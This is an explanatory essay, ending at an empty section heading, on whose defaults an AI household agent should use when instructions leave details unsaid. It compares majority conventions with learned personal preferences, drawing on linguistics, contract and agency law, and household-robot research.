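# Whose common sense should fill the gaps in underspecified instructions

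## What instructions leave unsaid

An instruction is underspecified when several different actions would satisfy it but the person who gave it would not accept all of them. Most everyday requests are underspecified. Two people who have shared a kitchen for years fill the gaps in each other's requests without noticing them. An AI agent, meaning a program or robot that carries out tasks for someone, has to fill the gaps by some rule, and which rule it should use is open to dispute. It could assume what most people would want, learn what its principal (the person it acts for) usually wants, or refuse to assume anything.

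Suppose someone tells a household agent to "put the shopping away and make soup". The bags hold eggs, tins and vegetables. The instruction leaves the agent to decide whether the eggs go in the refrigerator, which cupboard the tins go in, and whether the soup may contain meat stock.

Countries differ on whether to refrigerate eggs. American producers began washing and refrigerating them in the early 1970s, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in *How We Store Our Eggs and Why*, and Canada, Japan and Scandinavia followed. Most of the European Union does neither, and shops there keep eggs at room temperature. Europeans argue that an unwashed shell retains its cuticle, a thin membrane that keeps out Salmonella and other bacteria. In *How We Store Our Eggs*, USDA tells Americans to store eggs in the coldest part of the refrigerator and to leave refrigerated eggs out for no more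 than two hours.

Where the tins belong differs between households. *Tackling Food Waste*, a German study of chilled storage, cites a Europe-wide finding about refrigerators. People largely agreed on what goes in marked places such as the vegetable drawer, but they put meat, fish and leftovers on any shelf, and more than half of the consumers followed a system of their own. Kitchen cupboards have no marked place for tins, so people probably agree even less about where to put them. After a wrong guess, the principal has to search for a minute.

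Whether beef stock is acceptable in a soup depends on who is eating it. Someone who eats everything will not care, but someone who avoids meat on religious or moral grounds will find it unacceptable. If the agent does not mention the stock, that person may find out only after eating the soup, or never.

### Why speakers leave things out

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of why people say as little as they do. He described conversation as a cooperative activity in which each party expects the other's contribution to suit the purpose at hand. Two of his maxims, on quantity, say that a contribution should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. He offered a parallel from outside language: if you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six.

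Grice had doubts about the second maxim. He allowed that too much information might only waste time, and that a separate maxim of relevance might already rule it out. But he noted that extra detail can also mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. A flatmate who has refrigerated the eggs every week for three years may well wonder what went wrong last time if you tell them to "put the eggs in the fridge". Grice also admitted that he had framed the maxims too narrowly, as if people talked only to exchange information, and that the scheme needed widening to cover directing what other people do, which includes giving instructions.

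Together, the two maxims make an omission informative. A speaker who follows them leaves out what the listener can supply and nothing else, so a speaker who doesn't say where the eggs go is assuming that the listener knows. If the listener doesn't know, the speaker has misjudged them, and neither may notice until the eggs are in the wrong place.

People adjust what they leave out to suit the listener. The psychologist Herbert Clark's *Using Language* (1996) recounts an experiment in which a Harvard student named Kingsbury stopped pedestrians in Boston and asked the way to Jordan Marsh, a department store. When he asked in a local accent, he got brief directions. When he added that he was from out of town, the directions were longer, with more landmarks and a description of how to recognise the shop. He also got longer directions when he asked in a rural Missouri accent without saying he was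 from out of town.

Speakers can also be good judges of what others know. In a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss that Clark describes, Columbia University students rated how recognisable fifteen public figures would be to their fellow students, and the ratings correlated at 0.95 with how many students could name each face. The study only tested knowledge within one university, though, and a habit such as where people keep eggs may be harder to judge. Even in the recognition task, the students tended to assume that others knew what they knew. This is an example of false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view or habit.

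### Two places to look for the missing detail

What a listener can supply depends on what the two parties take themselves to share, which Clark and others call common ground. It is more than a coincidence of beliefs. On the version Clark prefers, which he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, a proposition p is common ground in a community when there is some basis b such that:

1. every member has information that b holds;
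2. b indicates to every member that every member has that information;
3. b indicates to the members that p.

Two flatmates who unpacked last week's shopping together can each rely on the other to know that the tins go on the left, because each saw where the tins went and saw that the other was there. If one of them had instead found the tins on the left while alone in the kitchen, both would know where the tins go, but neither could yet rely on the other knowing it.

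Clark divides common ground into communal and personal. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community. Once two people have established that they are both Californians, or both ophthalmologists, each can take for granted whatever members of that community take for granted. Personal common ground comes from experiences the two have had together. Clark compares the memory behind the communal kind to an encyclopedia with a chapter for each community, and the memory behind the personal kind to a diary.

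An agent needs different evidence for the two kinds of common ground. If the eggs are a matter of communal common ground, the agent should find out which community the principal belongs to and what its members do. Clark points out that communities nest, so these inferences can be more or less specific. A San Franciscan and a Los Angeleno can assume that they share what Californians know, but nothing more local. For the tins, the agent needs the diary, because facts about Californians don't determine where one household keeps them. An agent new to the house is in roughly the position Clark assigns to outsiders, who know what types of thing insiders know but not the things themselves. It can be sure that the tins have a place without knowing where that is. Private conventions can also differ greatly from public ones. Clark quotes examples of couples' idioms from earlier research, including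 one pair's use of "Let's go for a bike ride" as an invitation to smoke marijuana.

Choosing the soup stock draws on knowledge of both the principal's community and the principal personally. Belonging to a religious community that forbids certain meats is good evidence about what the principal will eat. But members vary in how strictly they observe the rule, so having seen this person turn down chicken broth twice is better evidence.

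An artificial agent has little personal or communal common ground with its users, according to the article on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Chatbots have no personal history to share, and nobody identifies them as Lutherans or electrical engineers. The only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with its users is that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether it can follow talk of leptons. The argument seems to understate what an agent can know. An agent may know a community's customs without belonging to it, and one that has put away the same family's shopping fifty times shares some history with them if it keeps records. The argument is stronger about what the speaker can assume. Bostonians could judge from Kingsbury's accent how much to spell out, but an agent gives its principal few such cues about what is safe to omit.

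### Indifference and unstated preference

Some omissions need no filling. If the bag holds six carrots and the soup takes three, the principal does not mind which three. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages*, call this indifferent underspecification, meaning that the speaker would accept any of the outcomes. They distinguish it from pragmatic underspecification, where the speaker has possibly implicit preferences and expects the listener to work them out from context. In the pragmatic case, a choice that goes against the speaker's preferences is a failure even if the instruction never stated them.

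Their formal version makes the difference easy to see. Let M be the set of all the ways the job could turn out. Let C_exp be the constraints that the instruction states and C_imp those that the person intends without stating, where each constraint c is a test that an outcome y passes, c(y) = 1, or fails, c(y) = 0. The acceptable outcomes are then

A = { y in M : c(y) = 1 for every c in C_exp and C_imp }.

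The stated constraints here are that the shopping is out of the bags and that there is soup. Many outcomes satisfy both, including a beef-stock soup for a vegetarian. That outcome lies outside A because "no meat" belongs to C_imp. Neither set of constraints specifies which three carrots to use, so any selection of three stays inside A.

An omitted feature is an aspect of the outcome that matters to the person but that the instruction does not mention. If a vegetarian asks only for soup, the type of stock is an omitted feature, but the choice of carrots is not, because it matters to nobody. We need to ask whose assumption should apply only for omitted features, since any assumption will do when the person is indifferent.

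Real cases are less tidy than the definition, and Wagner and colleagues list three situations that count as pragmatic. The speaker may have a clear intention and rely on shared knowledge to convey it. The speaker may instead have a latent preference and discover it only on seeing the result. For example, a principal who has never thought about how to cut carrots may object to large chunks in the bowl. Or the speaker may delegate, like a manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" and accepts the engineer's judgment within limits. Delegation looks much like indifference from outside, but a principal who lets the agent season a soup will still reject it if it contains a cup of salt.

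The instruction leaves gaps about both the carrots and the stock, and nothing in its wording shows the agent which gap is harmless and which is serious. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives household examples with the same structure. "Prepare an apple" does not specify whether to wash or cut the apple, or where to put it. The paper's test scenes also include two incompatible schemes for arranging the same foods in a refrigerator, both of which fit the wording of the instruction, though only one suits the person who lives there.

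### Whose default

A default is the value that someone assumes for a feature an instruction omits. It matters whose default it is. The personal default is the principal's own. The group default is the most common one in a culture, country or other group to which the principal belongs. The population default, or majority convention, is the one that most people in a stated population hold.

The word "stated" is essential there. Clark remarks that it makes no sense to call a word's meaning conventional without saying in which community, and the same applies to claims about how people store eggs. "Most people refrigerate eggs" is neither true nor false until someone says which people, and it also helps to say which practice. *A Comprehensive Study of Chicken Eggs Quality in Short- and Long-Term Storage* reports that American rules require storage at or below 4.4 °C throughout the production chain,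 while refrigeration is voluntary or not required in Mexico, Australia, Egypt and several other countries. Even so, 91% of respondents to an Australian survey, *Knowledge and Attitudes towards Handling Eggs in the Home*, said they kept their eggs in the fridge.

In India and Thailand too, many people refrigerate eggs that they bought at room temperature. Koppel, Suwonsichon and colleagues (2014), in *Eggs and Poultry Purchase, Storage, and Preparation Practices of Consumers*, surveyed about a hundred people each in India, Thailand and South Korea. All of the Indian respondents bought their eggs at room temperature, and 82% then refrigerated them. In Thailand 64% bought them at room temperature and 74% refrigerated them at home. In South Korea, where most bought them cold, 89% refrigerated them at home. These were convenience samples of people who owned a refrigerator, so the Indian figure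 in particular describes a narrower population than Indians in general. Individual households can differ from these majorities. *The Critical Role of Consumers in the Prevention of Foodborne Diseases*, an ethnographic study of Italian families, describes a household that always keeps its eggs in a basket on the kitchen surface. The eggs come daily from the family's own chicken coop, with the date on the shell. An agent that followed any of the majorities above would put this family's eggs in the wrong place.

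A system that never names a population will still favour one. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) put questions such as "When does the tax year end?" to 32 language models in 12 languages without specifying a country. Responses to the non-English questions included the American answer 50% of the time, whereas coincidence between countries' answers would account for 26%. When several countries shared a language, the models favoured those with larger populations. The harm was often slight, since the American answer appeared alongside the correct local one in 17.5% of responses and replaced it in 6.5%. The questions concerned facts, such as laws and dates, and a model might treat kitchen habits differently, but on these questions the models favoured populations that no user had chosen.

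### Three positions

An agent does not have to treat every omitted feature the same way. The right treatment for each depends on how much people agree about it, how serious a mistake would be, and how much trouble asking about it would cause.

The first position is that the agent should impute the population default. To impute is to fill in an omitted feature with a default and act on it without asking. The agent refrigerates the eggs if most people in the stated population do, unless the principal says otherwise.

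The second position is that the agent should assume the principal's personal default, which it learns from what that person has said, done and corrected. For example, it puts the tins where this household keeps them and makes the soup the way this person has liked it before, even if other households do these things differently.

The third position treats the stock as an open omission, meaning a feature that the instruction leaves out and the agent does not settle by assumption. The agent asks, or holds off on that part of the job until it knows. The reason to do this is the value of information, which is how much better the agent can expect to act with an answer than without one.

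## The case for assuming what most people would want

On its first day in a house, an agent has no record of what the household does and may have nobody to ask. All it can know is how people in some population behave. In the Thai survey, 74% of respondents refrigerated their eggs at home. If that figure held for the homes an agent served, refrigerating the eggs everywhere would be wrong in 26% of them. Refrigerating them in a random 74% of homes, to reflect the variety of Thai habits, would be wrong in about 38%, because the agent would match the household's habit in only 0.74² + 0.26², or about 62%, of homes.

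The same holds for any number of options. If a share p_i of the population holds default i, and the agent knows nothing that distinguishes this principal from the rest, choosing i is right with probability p_i. The agent therefore makes the fewest errors on average by choosing the most common default. But this counts errors without considering how serious they are, so putting eggs in the wrong place counts as much as using beef stock in a vegetarian's soup.

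The agent also needs almost no data about the person. It can follow the rule immediately, for a guest or in a holiday flat, without recording what anyone eats, which can reveal a religion or an illness. Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019), in *Consumertarian Default Rules*, make a related point about courts. Surveying disinterested people to find out what the median consumer expects is easier than establishing what one consumer expected when signing a contract, because consumers in a dispute take self-serving positions and judges cannot observe what they were thinking. The agent must still know which population to consult, so it needs at least something like the principal's country.

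Other people can predict what an agent will do if it assumes what most people would want. If everyone knows that household agents follow the local majority, that knowledge can serve as the shared basis for common ground, and the principal can leave the eggs out of the instructions with some confidence. A visiting relative who has never met the agent will know where to look for the eggs. An agent that has learned one person's habits is predictable only to people who know those habits.

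Finally, people with unusual wishes have a reason to state them. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's *Optimal Defaults in Consumer Markets* describes the standard theory of contracts, in which parties with atypical preferences opt out of a default that doesn't suit them. If people giving instructions do the same, a default based on what most people want fits those who say nothing better than it fits the population as a whole. Suppose that 80 people in 100 accept beef stock in soup and 20 do not. If half of the 20 mention it whenever they ask for soup, 90 people say nothing, and 80 of those, or 89%, accept beef stock. If 16 of the 20 mention it, the figure rises to 95%. This depends on people knowing when their wishes are unusual.

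### Filling gaps in contracts

No contract covers everything that might happen, so courts fill the gaps with default rules, which set the parties' obligations unless they agree otherwise. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, points out that courts cannot avoid having a default rule, because refusing to enforce any incomplete contract would itself be one. The agent in the kitchen is in the same position, since leaving the eggs on the counter until someone gives an instruction is also a choice about how to store them.

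A majoritarian default rule supplies the term that most parties would have chosen if they had dealt with the matter. Most American law professors now teach this approach, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024), which itself favours a rival view. Craswell gives two economic arguments for it:

- Some contingencies are so unlikely that writing a term for them costs more than it is worth. The parties will leave any default in place, so they get the benefit of a good term only if the default is a good one.
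- Other terms are worth writing but take time and money. A default that matches what most parties would have written saves them the expense.

Both arguments also apply to household instructions. Nobody tells an agent in advance what to do if the milk leaks onto the eggs, so its assumption determines what happens. People could say each week where the eggs go, but they would rather not.

The term most parties would want can be hard to identify. Strahilevitz and Luguri consider a car rental agreement with no term on who else may drive. Customers would plausibly agree that a spouse may. But a majoritarian rule should also reflect what rental companies want, which depends on accident rates, competition and whether customers would notice a stricter term. They therefore propose looking only at what consumers expect. A household agent is closer to this simpler case because it has no commercial interest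 in where the eggs go.

Craswell concedes that a single rule suits only some parties, and that the rest must either pay to contract around it or accept a worse term. But rules tailored to each pair of parties are more complex to draft, and where lawmakers cannot spell them out in advance, courts fall back on vague standards such as what is "reasonable". Litigation then costs more, courts make mistakes in individual cases, and the parties find it harder to predict which rule will apply to them. Some scholars instead favor a penalty default, which is a rule chosen because the parties dislike it, so that they will say what they want.

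### Polling the public on what a contract means

Judges who want to know how ordinary people understand a contract usually rely on their own sense of it. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) propose asking the public instead, using a three-step survey interpretation method.

1. Researchers recruit a large sample of disinterested people who resemble those bound by the contract. For a consumer contract that means the general public. For a contract between diamond dealers, as David Hoffman suggests in a review for Jotwell, it might mean other diamond dealers.
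2. The respondents read the disputed term and say how they understand it. Researchers can give different wordings to different respondents at random, to see whether clearer drafting would have changed the answer.
3. If a clear majority supports one meaning, the court adopts it. If there is no clear winner, the court treats the term as ambiguous.

*How To Interpret A Contract?* (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a test based on an Illinois insurance case. Rebecca Moore's neighbours paid her to look after their son at her house, and he was injured while she was preparing a meal for him and her own child. Her home insurance excluded injuries arising from "business pursuits", except for activities "ordinarily incident to nonbusiness pursuits". The trial court sided with the insurer and the appeal court with Moore. Of the respondents who read the original clause, 47% thought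 the policy did not cover the injury and 34% thought it did. Among those who read a shortened clause without the exception, the figures were 58% and 28%.

For the original clause, more people sided with the insurer than with Moore, but fewer than half sided with the insurer. The third step is for results like this. Courts have a separate rule of reading ambiguous terms against the party that wrote them, and Ben-Shahar and colleagues accept that Moore rightly won if the insurer's lead was too small to override that rule. A household agent that copied the whole method would need some equivalent for features on which no clear majority exists, which a rule of simply taking the most popular option lacks.

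Moore's case was about what words meant, whereas an omitted feature is something the instructions don't mention. Strahilevitz and Luguri applied the survey idea to issues that contracts don't address, asking 1,955 American adults about personal data. They asked some respondents, chosen at random, what companies are allowed to do and the others what companies should be allowed to do. Each question often had a clear majority answer, but the two majorities could be opposed. In the first group, 65% said that the phone company Verizon may store its customers' locations, while 65% of the second group said that it should not be allowed to.

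"What most people would want" can mean what they would expect or what they would prefer. Most people might expect an agent to make soup with a stock cube but prefer stock made from bones. Strahilevitz and Luguri think either measure is defensible for contracts as long as courts apply one consistently. For an agent, expectations seem to be the better guide to what a principal took for granted when giving the instruction, while preferences seem better for predicting whether the principal will like the soup.

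### Housekeep

Robotics researchers have built the majority's view into a test. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a simulated robot can tidy a house without being told which objects are out of place or where they belong. The right answers came from 372 people recruited online. Each person saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's surfaces and furniture into places where the object would be before tidying, places where it would be after tidying, and places where it was unlikely to be. They also ranked the places within the first two groups. The researchers collected ten such judgments for every pairing of 268 kinds of object with 17 kinds of room.

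The annotators disagreed, so the researchers counted a place as correct if more than half of them had put it in the "after tidying" group. Six votes out of ten counted the same as ten. Before measuring agreement, the researchers dropped the two most discordant judgments in each ten, which inflates the result. Even then, agreement for about 90% of the data was only "fair to moderate" on a standard scale that corrects for chance. People agreed most about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and little about fruit, medicines and packaged food, since packaged food may go in cabinets, on shelves, on the counter or in the refrigerator. This supports the suspicion that tins have no clear majority place.

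The robot relied on RoBERTa, an early language model trained on web text, for common sense. The researchers tried two ways of extracting household conventions from it. In one, RoBERTa filled in the missing word in a sentence about where in a room people usually put an object. In the other, they trained a small additional network on RoBERTa's word representations, using the human judgments for about 40% of the objects. They then scored how highly each method ranked the places that the majority had endorsed, with 1 as a perfect score. For kinds of objects absent from the training data, filling in the blank scored 0.42, slightly below the 0.46 of a random ranking, while the trained version scored 0.81. Much simpler word representations, given the same training, scored 0.76. Most of the useful knowledge therefore seems to have come from the annotators rather than the web text. RoBERTa was far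 weaker than today's models, so these results don't show how much current models know about household conventions.

The full system placed 30% of objects correctly when it had trained on that kind of object and 23% when it had not. A more lasting result comes from an idealised robot that the researchers gave the floor plan and the annotators' judgments. It placed every object correctly by the majority standard, but on average only about 65% of annotators agreed with each placement. If people's disagreements were independent from one object to the next, fewer than one person in five would approve of all four placements in a typical tidying job (0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18). They are probably not independent, because someone who stores one thing unusually may well store others unusually too, so the true share could be higher. But a robot that followed the majority perfectly would still leave many people with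 something to move.

### Where the majority is a poor guide

Following a narrow majority still gives the fewest errors, but that may not be worth much. Ben-Shahar and colleagues report another insurance test in which 51% of 1,000 respondents thought a policy did not cover a plane crash in international waters and 26% thought it did. The researchers call the insurer's reading "a clear majority winner", though nearly half of the respondents did not share it. Hoffman writes in Jotwell that the survey method leaves open how large a share should be enough, how much context to give respondents, and what to do when demographic groups differ. Strahilevitz and Luguri concede that neither their own rule nor a majoritarian one offers much help when opinion is almost evenly split.

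For some features, it is a mistake to ask what the majority would want. *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* argues that parties in varied trades will accept a court's default only if it works across their contexts. It adds that most missing terms don't meet this condition, because their content depends on the parties' circumstances. Similarly, the right shelf for the tins depends on which cupboards a house has and who needs to reach the tins. The agent can make its convention conditional, for example by asking where most people with a pantry keep tins. Each condition makes the guess more accurate, but it also leaves fewer people to generalise from and makes the rule harder for outsiders to predict.

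A more serious objection is that the majority may care little about a choice that matters a great deal to everyone else, as with the beef stock. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar give an example in which a privacy protection costs $30 per consumer to provide, 60% of consumers place no value on it, and 40% value it at $100. If opting out is too much trouble for anyone, a default that includes the protection is worth $10 per consumer on average (40% of $100, less $30), and the majority's preferred default is worth nothing. So the economic case for defaults does not always favour what most people would choose, and a defender of the population default has to limit it to features where the stakes are roughly even.

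Repeated use of the rule can also distort the evidence it relies on. Suppose that 70 households in 100 want their eggs refrigerated, agents refrigerate the eggs in all 100, and 10 of the other 30 households object and have their eggs moved out. Refrigerated eggs will then be found in 90 kitchens. An agent that learns the convention from those kitchens will be more confident in it than it should be, and the next agent may be even more confident.

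Legal scholars know a version of this problem, in which the law shapes what people expect and courts then use those expectations as a guide to the law. Strahilevitz and Luguri reply that earlier research, co-written by Strahilevitz, found privacy expectations broadly stable before and after significant changes in the law. That is only mildly reassuring for household agents. Few people follow changes in privacy law, so what they see an agent do in their own refrigerator may affect their expectations more. It would help if researchers asked people where they want their eggs instead of observing where they keep them.

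Defenders of the population default can answer much of this by pointing out that anyone who dislikes the default can override it, which takes only a sentence with an agent. In an example from Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, when the cost of opting out falls from $75 to $15, people who learn that they value a protection opt out of a default that lacks it. Asking an agent to use vegetable stock is easier than paying $15 to opt out.

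The reply depends on people knowing what the default is. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar observe that consumers who don't know it cannot tell whether their silence will hurt them, and that many have never worked out what they would prefer. Publishing the default is not enough, because people may not read it. Strahilevitz and Luguri cite research in which only one or two of every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement. An agent would do better to mention the beef stock before it opens the carton, and carry on unless the principal objects. It doesn't need to mention the eggs, because the principal will see them in the refrigerator and can move them.

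The agent also has to remember corrections. If it strictly followed the population default, the Italian family that keeps its eggs in a basket would have to correct it every time the hens laid. But if it remembers the first correction, it has begun to act on that family's personal default.

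## The case for learning one person's defaults

An agent acts for a particular principal. The Italian family with the egg basket has an agent to put away its own shopping, so where other households keep their eggs doesn't matter to the family. Once the agent knows what its principal means by an instruction, it no longer needs to consider what a typical person would mean, because the majority's habits were only a way to guess the principal's.

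Remembering corrections also prevents many repeat errors. Suppose 100 homes match the Thai survey, so 74 want their eggs refrigerated, and each gets a weekly delivery. Agents that always refrigerate the eggs will be wrong 26 times a week, or 1,352 times a year, always in the same 26 homes. If each of those households objects once and its agent remembers, the total for the year is 26. Housekeep's idealised robot followed the majority perfectly and still got only about 65% approval, whereas an agent that learns one household's habits is limited only by how consistent that household is.

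Human agents work on a similar principle. DeMott's *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike a trustee, who stands in for other people and decides what is best for them. The agent has a duty to interpret instructions as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time it acts. On this view, a principal who likes salty soup should get salty soup, even if most people would find it unpleasant and a doctor would advise against it.

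### Known meaning before reasonable meaning

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out American agency law in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. Section 2.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), ties an agent's authority to what the agent reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wishes. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints, deals with what the instructions leave out. The agent may take whatever steps are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, for example, but not a games console. To work out what the principal meant, the agent proceeds in this order:

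1. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning governs.
2. If it does not, it reads them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, any circumstances it has notice of, and its duty to the principal.

An agent that knows its principal uses "soup" for something without meat can rule out beef stock at step 1, no matter how many other people would accept it. Step 2 doesn't automatically produce the population default either, because a reasonable person in the agent's position would have unpacked this household's shopping and might well hesitate over beef stock after a month of bags with no meat.

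An exercise in Open Casebook applies the same rule. Anne manages the business of Pat, a photographer who has authorised her to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. From what Pat has told her, Anne believes she may not commit Pat to anything else. She endorses a cheque from a magazine that says on the back that endorsement releases all claims. Under the wording of section 2.02, she seems to have had no authority to release the claims, because she knew what Pat meant. The usual authority of business managers would matter only if she had not known.

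These rules do not legally bind a household agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents in the legal sense, and quotes a comment in the Restatement that computer programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. The article nevertheless uses agency law to think about AI. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that even explicit written instructions leave human and AI agents alike with discretion when they act. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on the duty of loyalty, which requires everything an agent does in its role to be for the principal's benefit. A household agent would fall short of that duty if it took silence about brands as permission to use a particular stock cube because its manufacturer had a deal with the maker.

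### Ranking the evidence

Commercial law has a longer ranking. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted, tells courts what to consult when they interpret an agreement. The text in force in New York is in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*. Courts first try to read all the evidence as consistent. If they cannot reasonably do so, they give priority in this order:

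1. Express terms, meaning what the parties agreed in words.
2. Course of performance, meaning how the parties have repeatedly acted under the present contract.
3. Course of dealing, meaning how they acted in earlier transactions with each other, if that gives them a common basis for understanding one another.
4. Usage of trade, meaning a practice so regular in a place, occupation or trade that people there can expect it.

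In the kitchen, an explicit instruction such as "leave the eggs out, I'm baking" outranks everything else. Without one, the agent should look first at where the eggs have gone each week under the present arrangement, then at where they went when the same principal hired it for a summer two years ago, and last at local custom. Anyone who relies on a trade usage must also prove that it exists and how far it extends, and a claim about "most people" must likewise specify which people.

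The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, which covers an older version of the rule, explains that conduct ranks so high because the parties know best what they meant by their words, and what they do under the agreement is the best indication of that meaning. The parallel with a household is imperfect, because a contract has two parties whose intentions count and an instruction has only one. But that is a reason to give the principal's conduct more weight, since nobody else's wishes compete with it.

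### When silence counts as approval

Repeated conduct by one party becomes a course of performance only if the other party knew about it, had an opportunity to object, and accepted it or let it pass. An agent that treats silence as approval needs the same test. If the agent puts the eggs in the refrigerator and the principal takes two out every morning without comment, the silence is good evidence of approval. But if the principal doesn't know that the agent makes soup with beef stock, silence is not evidence of approval, and an agent that only counted complaints would wrongly grow more confident with each bowl.

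The principal must have a chance to object, as well as know what the agent did. A principal who notices the tins on the wrong shelf may have no easy way to correct the agent, or may be on the phone and forget. According to the official comments, there must also be more than one occasion. The case notes printed with them mention a case in which a seller had twice protected a buyer from a price increase, and the court held that a jury could find two occasions sufficient. An agent should probably require more than two weeks without an objection, because a principal has less reason than a commercial buyer to watch what the other side is doing.

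Silence can even undo something that a party said. The law firm Benesch warns that buyers who keep accepting late deliveries or higher prices without objecting may have waived or modified their contract terms. Suppose a principal asked an agent to put the eggs in the refrigerator door, but has found them on the middle shelf for two months and said nothing. The principal may no longer mind, or may have given up. When it is unclear whether conduct shows what a term meant or shows that a party waived it, the Hawaii State Legislature comments state a preference for waiver where that is needed to keep contracts flexible and prevent surprise. The same preference would suit an agent, because recording the principal's silence as a waiver preserves the original request in case the principal wants to return to it. Recording that "in the door" had always meant the middle shelf would erase that request.

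An agent choosing the stock should perhaps not treat silence as permission. DeMott explains that a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's fiduciary duty, but only to a specific act or type of act, and only after the agent discloses the material facts. A general willingness to be represented isn't enough. The comparison is loose because using beef stock is a mistake rather than a betrayal, but a vegetarian could reasonably expect the agent to name the ingredient and wait for approval.

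### Personalised default rules

Courts already vary default rules by type of transaction, but seldom by person. Porat and Strahilevitz (2014), in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, propose that people should get the default terms they would probably have chosen for themselves. Their main mechanism works as follows:

1. A government agency or an industry consortium recruits a million "guinea pigs" from the American population of about 315 million, and pays them modestly.
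2. The guinea pigs receive detailed information about possible contract terms, take their time, and choose.
3. Analysts look for patterns that connect these choices with personality, demographic characteristics and past behaviour.
4. Everyone else gets the terms that the most similar guinea pigs chose. They can inspect the profile behind those terms, ask for changes to it, or contract for something different.

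Inheritance shows what this might achieve. When someone dies without a will, a default rule divides the estate, usually without regard to the dead person's sex. Yet in research that Porat and Strahilevitz cite, 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. Suppose that equal numbers of fathers and mothers die without wills and that they would have chosen as those with wills did, an assumption the two scholars say needs testing. If anything less than the whole estate counts as a single option, a rule that gave the spouse everything would match the wishes of 44.5% of these people, and a rule that gave the spouse only part would match 55.5%. Separate rules that gave widows everything and widowers part would match 60.5%.

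Knowing someone's sex therefore adds only five percentage points. The more ambitious version would use far more information. A court would examine how the dead person behaved as a consumer, find people who closely resembled them, and use those people's wills as a template.

Even then, the result is the default of people who resemble the principal rather than of the principal alone, and it will be wrong for any principal who differs from those people. Seeing where a family keeps its tins gives an agent better evidence than any comparison with similar families. The comparison is more useful for features the agent has not yet seen, although it can lead to stereotyping.

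Porat and Strahilevitz consider nine drawbacks, and concede a good deal on several of them.

| Drawback | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Buyers who pay the same price get different rights, so some subsidise others. | Uniform rights create subsidies too. Personalising prices as well would remove them. |
| People may change their behaviour to get better terms. | Firms keep many of their predictors secret, and a pretence is costly and hard to keep up. |
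| Merchants may exploit what they know about customers. | The objection has force, but firms already collect this information. |
| People will not know which terms apply to them. | They know their own tastes, and a seller can show them the terms on request. |
| Precedents will fragment, because no two litigants are alike. | This is a real cost. Courts could personalise only where a contract is silent, or leave the task to firms and agencies. |
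| Statistics stereotype people, and some protections are too important to remove on a statistical guess. | Every default rests on statistics. Fundamental protections can stay in place until someone explicitly waives them. |
| Preferences may reflect past subordination, as when wives take their husbands' surnames. | Rules based on sex alone are undesirable here. Rules that combine many characteristics may be acceptable. |
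| Personalisation needs private data. | There is a trade-off, but profiles could also identify people who value privacy and switch off tracking for them. |
| People change. | Personality is fairly stable in adulthood, and anyone can reject the personalised terms. |

The point about fundamental protections applies to a household agent, though the points about prices and precedents hardly do. Porat and Strahilevitz accept that a society may prefer to have some people pay for a warranty they don't want rather than have others lose one they badly need. An agent that has only inferred from someone's shopping and neighbourhood that they eat meat faces a similar choice. It could use vegetable stock until the principal has told it that beef is fine.

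### Starting with no evidence

The agent's lack of evidence on its first day is a weaker objection to this position than it seems, because both legal rankings already use what people in general do or mean as a last resort. Someone who favours personal defaults can start from the majority convention and move away from it as they learn about the principal. How quickly they should do so depends on how much people differ and how consistent each person is.

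But the agent has to start over with each new kind of choice. A year of putting away eggs teaches it nothing about which stock to choose, so it needs to track which preferences it has learned and which it is still guessing. *EpiPersona* (2026), a method for modelling individual preferences, instructs a language model to infer only what the person's history and the current context reasonably support, and to enter "null" for anything else. A household agent with a blank entry for stock might still have to choose one, but the blank would show that the choice was based on other people's habits. If the agent recorded its first guess instead, after a few months it couldn't distinguish that guess from something the principal had said.

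### Habits that are not preferences

People often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which is mainly about online platforms that optimise for engagement, cites evidence of inconsistent preferences in grocery shopping, charitable giving and film watching. A principal may buy the saltiest stock cubes every week and wish they didn't. Other habits reflect no wish at all. The tins may be on the top shelf because the previous tenant kept them there, or because the agent put them there in its first week and nobody bothered to move them.

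For the narrower purpose of interpreting an instruction, a habit is still good evidence. Someone who asks for soup on a Tuesday evening probably expects the usual soup, even if they have mixed feelings about the salt. An agent that quietly reduced the salt for the principal's own good would be acting like a trustee. If the principal has said that they want to eat less salt, that statement outweighs the habit under the commercial ranking, which places words above conduct.

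A wish that the principal has never voiced is harder to learn. More observation won't reveal it, because the agent is observing the behaviour that the principal regrets. Separating lasting preferences from passing ones doesn't help much either. *EpiPersona* tries to do this by using a model to identify which stable preference best explains why a user chose one answer over another. That might stop an agent from treating one evening's craving as a rule, but a regretted habit can last for decades. The agent would have to ask about the wish, or at least make it easy for the principal to mention it.

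### Preferences that change

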